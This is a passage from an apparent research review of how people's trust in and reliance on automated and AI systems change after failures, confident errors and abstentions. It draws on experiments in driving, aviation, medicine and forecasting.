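The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older model that updates trust by a linear rule. It used each person's ratings from ten training trials and from every tenth trial afterwards. The model fit some people poorly. Guo and Yang distinguish "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust settles as the model predicts, from "oscillators", whose trust keeps swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low throughout. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. A single failure would hardly change a disbeliever's ratings, and an oscillator's ratings might change sharply even without a failure.

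*TIP* (2023) extends trust modelling to teams of several people and robots, where trust can also spread from person to person. In Guo and Yang's model, every event must be a success or a failure, and a fallback doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a researcher codes a handover as a failure, the model will predict a loss of trust even when the handover prevented a crash.

### The pull of the latest event

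The Beta model gives an event from an hour ago the same weight as one from a moment ago. Most people do not seem to learn this way. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared seven models of learning using data from 240 university students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right, then estimated the probability that it would be right about the next one. In most groups, the aid's reliability changed during the session without warning.

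A Bayesian model with a fixed reliability, much like the benchmark above, was the best description of at most 9 per cent of students in any group, counting only students whose data clearly favoured one model. The most successful model overall was a "two-kernel delta rule". A delta rule moves an estimate by a fixed fraction, α, of the gap between the outcome and the old estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

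This is a step-by-step version of Lee and See's equation for trust. Because α does not shrink with experience, recent events always count for more than old ones. In the two-kernel version, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate and normally uses the slow one. If the two differ enough, the person switches to the fast one, as if the system might have changed.

In the group whose aid was always 75 per cent reliable, the slow rate averaged about 0.01, the fast rate 0.44 and the gap that triggers a switch 0.31. Suppose someone with these values begins with both estimates at 90 per cent and sees one failure. The slow estimate falls to 89 per cent and the fast one to 50 per cent. The gap between them now exceeds 0.31, so the person reports the fast estimate of 50 per cent. After one success, the fast estimate recovers to 72 per cent, the gap falls below 0.31, and the person switches back to the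 slow estimate of 89 per cent.

Average values may not describe any particular student, but the example shows how a person can react far more strongly than the benchmark allows and then recover far too quickly. A similar pattern might explain why Kraus's drivers recovered quickly. Giving the latest event extra weight is also more sensible than the benchmark suggests when a system's reliability can change, as it did for most of these students.

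Other students did not appear to learn at all. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no updating fit best for 7 to 47 per cent, depending on the group. The share was highest in the group where the aid's reliability dropped only briefly from 90 to 70 per cent.

### When the reported belief does not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined this lack of change more closely. It reanalysed an experiment in which 240 participants used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each task. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The failures were again wrong answers.

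Biswas and colleagues use the same kind of Beta model as their benchmark. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. Where possible, the researchers used these responses to work out how much past experience each person's starting belief was equivalent to. On average, reported beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would match it).

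In 67.3 per cent of trials, the reported belief did not change, so this average does not mean that people typically made half the right adjustment. In the trials where it did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the benchmark. That figure probably overstates how well participants adjusted, because leaving out the trials without movement tends to raise the slope. Biswas and colleagues therefore present it as a description of the data, not as proof that people learn almost perfectly once they start.

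An unchanged report can also be correct. After one failure, the experienced operator in the benchmark should go from 90 to 89.1 per cent, and anyone who rounds to the nearest 5 would still report 90. But rounding is unlikely to explain all unchanged reports. Some participants never changed their report in 30 trials, although the feedback differed from their beliefs about as much as it did from other participants' beliefs. At the start of a task, both groups' estimates were about 30 percentage points from the AI's actual accuracy. By the end, the participants who changed their reports had reduced this error to 21 points, while those who never did were still 30 points off.

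Biswas and colleagues separate three problems that an average can hide: a person may not change their belief, may change it too little, or may change it but rely on the system as before. These problems may need different remedies. A running summary of the system's performance might help someone who ignores individual failures, while someone whose belief has changed may need help acting on it. Their analysis does not test these remedies.

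People may also decide that a system has failed when no one has confirmed it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge from 160 photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their answer, but never learned the person's true age. In 5.2 per cent of cases, the AI contradicted a participant who was at least 90 per cent sure and who then barely changed their answer. Kovach and colleagues classed these cases as "obvious mistakes" by the AI.

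After such a case, participants revised their next answer 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent after other cases. This gap probably overstates the effect of one apparent mistake, because a case counts only if the person hardly moves, so people who rarely listen to the AI are more likely to produce one. When Kovach and colleagues allowed for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the drop shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant, though people still moved slightly less far towards the recommendation.

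The AI may have been right in these cases. It judged 76 per cent of the photographs correctly overall, while participants judged 62 per cent correctly before seeing its advice. A confident operator can easily mistake a correct warning for an error, and could make the same mistake about a fallback that looks unnecessary.

### When belief and behaviour part

Kovach and colleagues also told about half of their participants how accurate the AI was overall and for people over and under 21. In a survey after the task, these participants estimated that an "over 21" recommendation was right 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 per cent in the other group. But both groups revised their answers in much the same way and ended up right about 66 per cent of the time. Following every recommendation would have raised that to 76 per cent.

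Trained operators can show a similar gap. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 active-duty US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute simulated trials, each aviator tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and answered communications at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

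Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how long they used it. The automation's reliability made no significant difference either. The type of task mattered more. Aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 87 per cent of trials for resource management and 75 per cent for tracking, but in only about 36 per cent for communications and system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

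With only 17 aviators, Ranes and colleagues could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators may also have been unable to tell in five minutes whether the automation was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, particularly while handling four tasks. Still, the result fits Lee and See's point that workload can keep people using a system they have come to trust less. After a fallback, a busy operator may have little choice but to switch the system back on.

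People can lose trust in a system even as it improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had participants judge which of two colours dominated an image, with advice from an automated aid. One group's trust kept falling over 300 trials while the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. Trust also fell in a second group, whose aid got worse. But in both groups, performance followed the aid's reliability, which suggests that people kept using advice they said they trusted less.

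Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they had little way to notice that the aid had improved. The Dalhousie researchers suggest that people whose aid performed poorly at first stopped paying attention to it. This is an example of Lee and See's feedback loop, in which low trust keeps people from seeing the evidence that could restore it.

Two follow-up experiments from the same laboratory did not find the fall in trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the task with 80 online participants, who now gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or deteriorated. The switch rate tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it deteriorated. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was significant.

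Reliance thus seemed to follow reliability without any change in trust, but participants may not have noticed that the aid was changing. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. They would then switch to its answer more often even if their opinion of the aid had not changed. Holland and colleagues could not check this because they did not measure confidence in individual answers.

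Lack of feedback does not fully explain the flat trust ratings. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told another 80 online participants the correct answer after every trial. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with a poor one, but neither group's trust changed significantly as reliability changed. Performance again rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign of complacency. This is weak evidence that reliance changed, because someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 50 per cent in the worst block and 100 per cent in the best.

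## One visible error and later use of AI advice

Someone who loses faith in an AI's advice can usually turn to a colleague, an expert or their own judgement instead. Their response to an error therefore depends on how they rate the alternative as well as the AI. Nearly all the experiments on this question showed lay people a failure (wrong advice or a wrong alarm) rather than a fallback.

### Algorithm aversion

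In five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) first showed participants forecasts from a statistical model, a human forecaster, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. The forecasts concerned the success of MBA students in some studies and the number of airline passengers from each US state in others.

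Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. In one of the two tasks, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. The effect appeared whether the alternative was the participant's own forecasts or another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

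Losing confidence in a model faster than in a person can be rational. Suppose someone expects a model to be right 95 per cent of the time and a colleague 70 per cent, each based on 20 cases. Under the Beta benchmark, one error lowers the estimate for the model to 90.5 per cent and the estimate for the colleague to 66.7 per cent. The model's estimate falls more because it started higher, but the model is still the better choice. Algorithm aversion is harmful when it leads people to switch to the worse forecaster.

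These studies do not isolate the effect of a single error, because numerical forecasts are almost never exactly right and participants who watched the model saw a series of errors of different sizes.

Participants also had to choose one forecaster or the other, whereas many operators can adjust a system's output. In a follow-up by the same team, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though this may be because better-run firms are more likely to use algorithms.

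Later research has not found a general dislike of algorithms. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, cite other experiments in which people preferred algorithms to human judgement, a pattern known as algorithm appreciation. They note that reliance depends partly on whether people see a task as objective or subjective.

An older experiment found the opposite reaction to an error. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which participants received recommendations from teammates they believed to be humans or robots. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. Ross measured agreement shortly after the error, while Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to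 commit to one forecaster. People might forgive a robot's error at first and still prefer a human for the long run, but no experiment covered here compared the two decisions.

### The first-failure effect

Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention HMI 02-03*, reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and argued that the first failure can reduce trust and reliance more than later failures do, particularly after a long faultless period has raised expectations. They also argued that the effect depends largely on what people have heard about the system beforehand. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes the effect as a strong anchor for everything that follows. The first claim is about the size of the drop and the second is about how long it lasts, so either could be true without the other.

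The Beta benchmark supports only part of this. A newcomer with a Beta(18, 2) belief should lower their estimate by 4.3 percentage points after a first failure and by another 3.9 if a second follows immediately. But if 30 successes come first, the first failure should lower the estimate by only 1.9 points. A larger drop after a long faultless period makes sense only if the operator suspects that the system has changed.

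Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, tested the claim by varying when the errors occurred within a session. In his main experiment, 120 adults, half aged about 20 and half about 70, operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They steered by hand while an automated system warned them of deer ahead. To check for deer themselves, they had to hold down the space bar to see outside, and they couldn't steer while doing so. Not checking was therefore a direct measure of reliance on the system.

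The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the system was wrong in 11 of them. Depending on the group, the errors came throughout the hour, only in the first half or only in the second half. For some groups, ten were false alarms, and for others, ten were misses (silent failures). The last error was always of the opposite kind.

Sanchez counted how many people checked just before and just after each error, and found no drastic change after most of them. For the first error, the numbers of younger adults changed as follows, with ten people in each group:

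| Errors occurred | Checked alarms, after a false alarm | Checked alarms, after a miss | Checked quiet periods, after a false alarm | Checked quiet periods, after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| In the first half | +3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| In the second half | +3 | +5 | +1 | +1 |

Sanchez sees partial evidence for a first-failure effect in the bottom row, where the first error followed 30 minutes without one. That evidence is thin because the increase after a first false alarm was just as large when the false alarm came early. It therefore comes mainly from five people in one group, who began checking alarms after the system missed a deer, even though a miss happens when there is no alarm.

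The results are clearer evidence against a lasting anchoring effect from early errors. People who saw errors only in the first half trusted the system more at the end than those who saw them in the second half, and checked less overall than those who saw errors throughout. But older adults kept checking alarms during the faultless second half, even though they rated the system as highly reliable.

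Over the hour, most younger participants learned what kind of error to expect. Those who had seen false alarms kept checking alarms but relaxed in quiet periods, while those who had seen misses did the reverse. Learning this took about half an hour when errors began early. When errors began after 30 faultless minutes, the two groups were treating alarms differently within about 12 minutes, perhaps because they already knew the system well.

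The drawback of this adjustment was that most participants missed the one error of an unfamiliar kind. Including a separate group of farmers, 123 of 140 missed it, a detection rate of 12 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the other errors. An operator who has learned from one visible failure may watch closely for a repeat and overlook a different fault.

The separate group of 20 farmers was Sanchez's closest equivalent to experienced operators. They relied on alarms less than the younger adults did, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Sanchez suggests that farmers may regard any error as a permanent malfunction. But professional experience does not always make people more cautious. Sanchez cites a 1996 experiment by Riley in which pilots relied on faulty automation more than students did, though the task was unlike flying and mistakes had only minor consequences.

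### Early, late and severe errors

In Sanchez's experiment, late errors damaged trust more than early ones. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. They had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues conclude that people who have had time to build trust are more tolerant of an occasional error.

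That agrees with the benchmark, in which one case matters less to someone with more experience. But a significant fall after early errors and a non-significant fall after late errors do not, on their own, show that the two falls differed.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied how serious an error was as well as when it happened. They asked 364 people to imagine working as military operators or social media moderators and showed them an AI's verdicts on 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, either the first image, the last or one in between. A comparison group saw no error. A separate panel of 117 people had judged which mistakes were severe.

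Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image. Ratings averaged 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military scenario, people who saw a minor error at the end trusted the AI about as much as those who saw no error, so a late error did not reduce trust merely by being recent. In the social media scenario, no differences between groups were significant, but with about 23 people in each group, Freel and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference.

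One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This reaction may be sensible. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 of 14 cases and checking a case takes two minutes. If correcting an error takes ten minutes, checking every case saves an average of 10 / 14 = 0.7 minutes per case, which is less than the check takes. If correcting an error takes 100 minutes, checking saves 7.1 minutes per case and is worthwhile. Seeing a severe error can teach people how serious the AI's errors can be, even if they learn nothing new about how often it is wrong. The outcome bias that Yang and colleagues found is harder to defend, because their participants judged the same kind of wrong advice more harshly when they happened to follow it.

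Some of the disagreement about timing comes from when researchers measure trust. Ebinger and colleagues compare two earlier experiments with opposite results. In one, researchers gave a questionnaire at the end and found that late failures harmed trust more. In the other, researchers added up ratings from the whole session and found that early failures harmed it more. Ebinger and colleagues argue that the second method missed much of the loss after a late failure, because the session ended before trust had recovered.

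An invented example shows how both results can arise from identical reactions. Two people rate their trust ten times, starting at 6 out of 7. A failure lowers trust to 4, and each later rating closes half the remaining gap. One person sees the failure just before the third rating and the other just before the tenth:

| Measure | Early failure | Late failure | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall | 2.0 | 2.0 | No difference |
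| Final rating | 6.0 | 4.0 | Late failure is worse |
| Average of all ten ratings | 5.6 | 5.8 | Early failure is worse |

Freel and colleagues measured only a final rating, and Sanchez used a trust questionnaire that covered the whole session. People who saw an early error had seen many correct results since, while people who saw a late error had seen few or none. A fairer test would compare the falls immediately after each error, as Ebinger and colleagues did when they found no significant effect of timing, and then measure recovery over the same number of later cases.

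### Errors on easy tasks

An AI that fails at something simple may seem less competent than one that fails at something hard. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in their 2006 paper, *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. Participants looked for targets with an automated aid. If the aid had made mistakes on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they needed it most. This worsened their own performance.

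This reaction is reasonable if the same things are difficult for people and for machines, because an aid that misses an obvious target would then probably miss a faint one too. But modern AI systems can fail at counting the letters in a word and still do well on tasks that people find very hard, so an error on an easy task is a poor guide to how the system handles difficult work.

Anthis and colleagues looked for the same effect with generative AI. They showed each of 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A random price decided whether they could buy, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. They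 did not see the results of their own prompts until the end.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Expected reward at the demonstrated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Those who had seen one error bid far below what the tool's record justified, while those who had seen five bid only slightly below it. The last column assumes participants could write prompts as good as those in the demonstrations. If they doubted this or disliked the risk, a low bid was not necessarily a mistake.

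The experiment had no group that saw ten successes and no errors, so it did not measure how much the first error changed bids.

Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, which was not a significant difference. There could still be an effect of two or three cents, about as much as that of two additional errors. Errors on simple diagrams did lower participants' opinion of how useful AI would be to them, based on questionnaires before and after. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

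The average bid may hide some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving their average unchanged. Participants had a good chance of noticing this, because the errors followed a clear pattern and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual weaknesses if they know what those weaknesses are. They propose testing errors whose pattern is harder to spot.

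Beliefs and bids may also respond differently to errors. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people gave lower estimates of a system's accuracy after errors on easy tasks. These estimates measure beliefs about the system, while a bid also depends on the price, the reward and the person's attitude to risk.

### Confident errors

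When an AI gives a wrong answer and reports 95 per cent confidence in it, the user has reason to doubt its stated confidence as well as its answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had participants bet on whether an AI's answers were right after seeing how confident it was. A few confidently wrong answers damaged trust and made participants less successful at betting, and recovery was very slow. Correct answers given with low confidence also harmed trust, but in a different way.

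A strong reaction can be justified here. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an AI is well calibrated or overconfident. When it reports 95 per cent confidence, the calibrated kind is right 95 per cent of the time and the overconfident kind only 70 per cent. One wrong answer at that level raises the probability that the AI is overconfident from 50 to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86 per cent

The user should now expect such answers to be right 74 per cent of the time, down from 82.5 per cent. Six correct answers at the same confidence are needed to bring the probability that the AI is well calibrated back to about 50 per cent. An error at 60 per cent confidence would be much weaker evidence of poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated AI is wrong in 40 per cent of those cases.

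The 2023 experiment used several errors rather than one, and the AI only recommended answers to multiple-choice questions on maths and trivia. Current language models express confidence mainly through their wording, which users may read differently from a percentage. Li and Steyvers's 2026 experiment is evidence that people learn to interpret stated confidence, but it measured learning over many answers and did not isolate the effect of one confident error.

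### Spread to other functions and systems

A failure can also reduce trust in things that did not fail. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation had failed but there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust in five automated devices on the aircraft.

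People who had read about the masks gave all five devices lower trust ratings. In most cases, their trust in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks. Winter and colleagues call this system-wide trust, in contrast to component-specific trust, which changes only for the device that failed.

They consider the reaction partly illogical because the devices work independently. But one airline maintains all of them, so a passenger could reasonably take a fault in the masks as a sign of poor maintenance. A failed video screen would be weaker evidence about the landing gear, and the survey did not test whether people make that distinction. The participants were also imagining themselves as passengers, with no control over the devices.

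Winter and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments in which students monitored gauges with automated aids. Keller and Rice (2010) used two gauges, and one unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one. Rice and Geels (2010) found the same with four gauges, even when they told participants exactly how reliable each aid was. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, only one of which had an unreliable aid, and distrust still spread to the others. The spread was stronger when the unreliable aid gave false alarms than when it missed problems. In all three experiments, the aid kept failing throughout the session, so a single failure could have a smaller effect.

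Other evidence suggests that people do distinguish between aids, though imperfectly. Ross found that participants adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's reliability. But a second teammate of different reliability biased their judgment of the first and their reliance on it. The size and direction of this bias depended on whether the teammates were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. An operator with several AI tools may therefore know which one is worse and still misjudge the better one.

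Distrust can extend to systems that the person has never used. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported 13 studies of AI failures in government, with 3,724 participants in total. Participants generalised one AI system's failure to another AI system more than they generalised one official's failure to another official. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are. Participants learned about the failures second-hand, so the studies provide little evidence about operators who have their own experience of the second system.

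How much one system's failure should lower trust in another depends on what the two have in common. Two services built on the same language model may well share a fault, so a user who sees one fail can reasonably become wary of both. An error by a benefits algorithm is much weaker evidence about an unrelated system that reads X-rays.

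## When the system declines to advise

When a system abstains, the user has to decide that case without advice and may treat the system's later advice differently. Researchers have mostly measured these two effects in separate experiments.

### Missed treatments after an abstention

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 US clinicians instead of lay volunteers. Nearly all worked in hospital medicine, and the median time in practice was five years. In an online survey, they read case descriptions based on real records and chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and heart failure often cause this condition, and a patient may have several of them or none. Each illness needs its own treatment, so every case required three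 decisions.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each possible cause from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers, who knew the correct diagnoses, picked out 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and about 90 per cent of those 28 were wrong. Roughly half of the clinicians saw all the predictions for their patients. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the selected predictions, but still saw the others.

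The clinicians' decisions about the 28 affected conditions turned out as follows:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The wrong predictions led clinicians to miss more needed treatments and to give more unnecessary ones. Withholding those predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw them. The rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 per cent was statistically significant, but the accuracy gap between 62 and 55 per cent was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that a missed treatment may do more harm in this condition than an unnecessary one, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to the effect on patients.

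Clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the AI had found no disease. Suppose the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and 20 for COPD, but none for pneumonia. A clinician may assume that clear signs of pneumonia would have produced a high score, and decide against antibiotics.

That inference would be sound for some systems. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have pneumonia and the AI abstains on 20 of the 100. If only 2 of those 20 have pneumonia, an abstention is good evidence against it. If 8 of the 20 have it, the rate is the same 40 per cent as among all patients, so an abstention is no evidence either way. The clinicians had no such figures. They had read that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it abstains, and could not continue until they had selected this statement, but they may not have remembered it when treating patients.

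Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias as an explanation, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. A high score for heart failure brings that diagnosis to mind, so the clinician may be less likely to look for a second cause.

Neither explanation fully fits the results. Both predict that clinicians would treat the withheld condition less often whether or not the patient had it, so unnecessary treatments should have been less common than without AI. They were not, but the estimate is so imprecise (a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 68 per cent) that a fall remains possible. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have caused some of the extra misses in the later cases.

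Most of the increase came from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool. Their rate of missed treatments rose from 30 per cent without AI to 43 per cent when the AI abstained, compared with a rise from 35 to 37 per cent among the 78 who had used one. Their rate of unnecessary treatments also rose slightly, from 38 to 42 per cent, which looks more like poorer judgement than reluctance to treat. But the experiment was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not explain the difference.

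### Why simulations can mislead

Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention without testing it on people. They collect the AI's answers and people's unaided answers to the same cases, and then combine the two. For a system that decides the remaining cases itself, the estimate is

combined accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the system's coverage, a is its selective accuracy, and h is how accurate unaided people are on the cases it withholds. The calculation assumes that people who know an AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would if there were no AI.

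Suppose a system answers 80 per cent of cases with 95 per cent accuracy, and unaided people get 62 per cent of the rest right. The estimated overall accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 62 = 88.4 per cent. If the system's abstention lowers people's accuracy to 55 per cent, as it may have done for the clinicians, the true overall accuracy is 87 per cent.

The error looks small because combined accuracy hides a change in the kind of mistake. A simulation using the rates that Jabbour and colleagues found would predict 31 missed treatments for every 100 conditions that patients had but the system declined to advise on. The clinicians missed 42. A hospital that chose the system because it expected few missed treatments would have relied on the wrong figure.

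### Withholding the whole output

In another experiment, telling people that the AI had abstained improved their decisions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti had taken the photographs, in which animals can be distant or well camouflaged. The AI had abstained on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its underlying prediction was right for half. Each participant saw some photographs with a notice that the AI had abstained, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither.

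Participants' accuracy was as follows, with the right-hand column worked out from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of abstention | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Notice of abstention | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the AI had abstained but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because the notice marked a photograph as difficult. They did not measure how long people took, which might have tested this idea. Recognising that a case is difficult may not be enough to improve a decision. Jabbour's clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI), yet they missed more treatments.

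The results may differ because of what else was on the screen. Participants looking at a photograph had one question to answer, and the AI's output on it was either shown in full or missing entirely. The clinicians saw a gap where one prediction was missing, next to predictions about related conditions, which could direct their attention elsewhere or make the gap look like a negative finding. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and the participants' training. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise, though the notice also helped two wildlife experts who tried the task.

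The photographs also help to show when an AI should withhold a doubtful prediction. Compared with no message at all, seeing a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. Correct predictions helped less because people already agreed with about 70 per cent of them unprompted. If p is the share of these predictions that are right, showing them pays off only if

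5.1 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above 63 per cent. Across all the photographs on which it abstained, the AI would have been right about 58 per cent of the time, so it was better to hide its predictions.

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found that wrong suggestions did even more damage. They had 108 lay participants decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". Participants labelled 76 per cent of these correctly when the system made correct suggestions, 69 per cent when it abstained and 42 per cent when its suggestions were wrong. At these rates, showing suggestions is better than abstaining only if more than 79 per cent of them are right, which is a demanding standard for the cases on which a system is least sure.

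People were often unaware of this influence. In the group given wrong suggestions, 56 per cent said the suggestions had not affected their decisions. The experiment had no group that worked without a system, so it cannot show whether people decide differently after an abstention than they would alone.

### Acceptance of later advice

An abstention reveals a limit of the system, which could make it look less competent. Papenmeier and colleagues found no sign of this when they asked participants to rate the system from 1 to 7 after the task:

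| Behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Performance | Competence | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstentions | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestions | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of these differences was significant, but that is weak evidence that abstaining doesn't lower ratings. With about 36 people in each group, the true competence rating could be roughly 0.6 points lower for the abstaining system than for the one with wrong suggestions, a gap as large as the drop in trust after Kraus's safe stop. Wrong suggestions on all ten ambiguous phrases also barely changed the ratings, because participants never learned the correct labels. A reaction to abstentions might easily fail to show up in the ratings too.

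*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to later advice. Its 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest retirement savings. Each question had two good answers and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they had been right.

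The AI advised all participants on the first two questions. In one group, it then abstained on two of the next four questions, chosen at random, and displayed the message "No advice available." In the other group, it advised on every question. On the last two questions, the AI recommended a good answer that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

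The results depended on how people saw their own expertise. Wolczynski and colleagues classed the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest as experts, although they were not necessarily professionals:

| | Always advised | Two abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Later advice accepted, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Later advice accepted, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5), self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
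| Mental burden (1 to 5), others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Self-rated experts accepted more of the AI's later advice if it had abstained earlier, while the other participants accepted slightly less. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the decrease among the other participants was not significant by itself. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the abstentions. The abstentions also did not significantly change participants' confidence in the AI's recommendations, so this is another case in which reliance changed without a clear change in attitude.

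Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to keep comparing it with the AI's, and that abstentions give them a rest. The burden ratings support this, since only the self-rated experts found the abstaining AI less demanding. But in the researchers' analysis, lower burden explained only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. Participants also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so the ratings cannot establish that lower burden came before higher acceptance.

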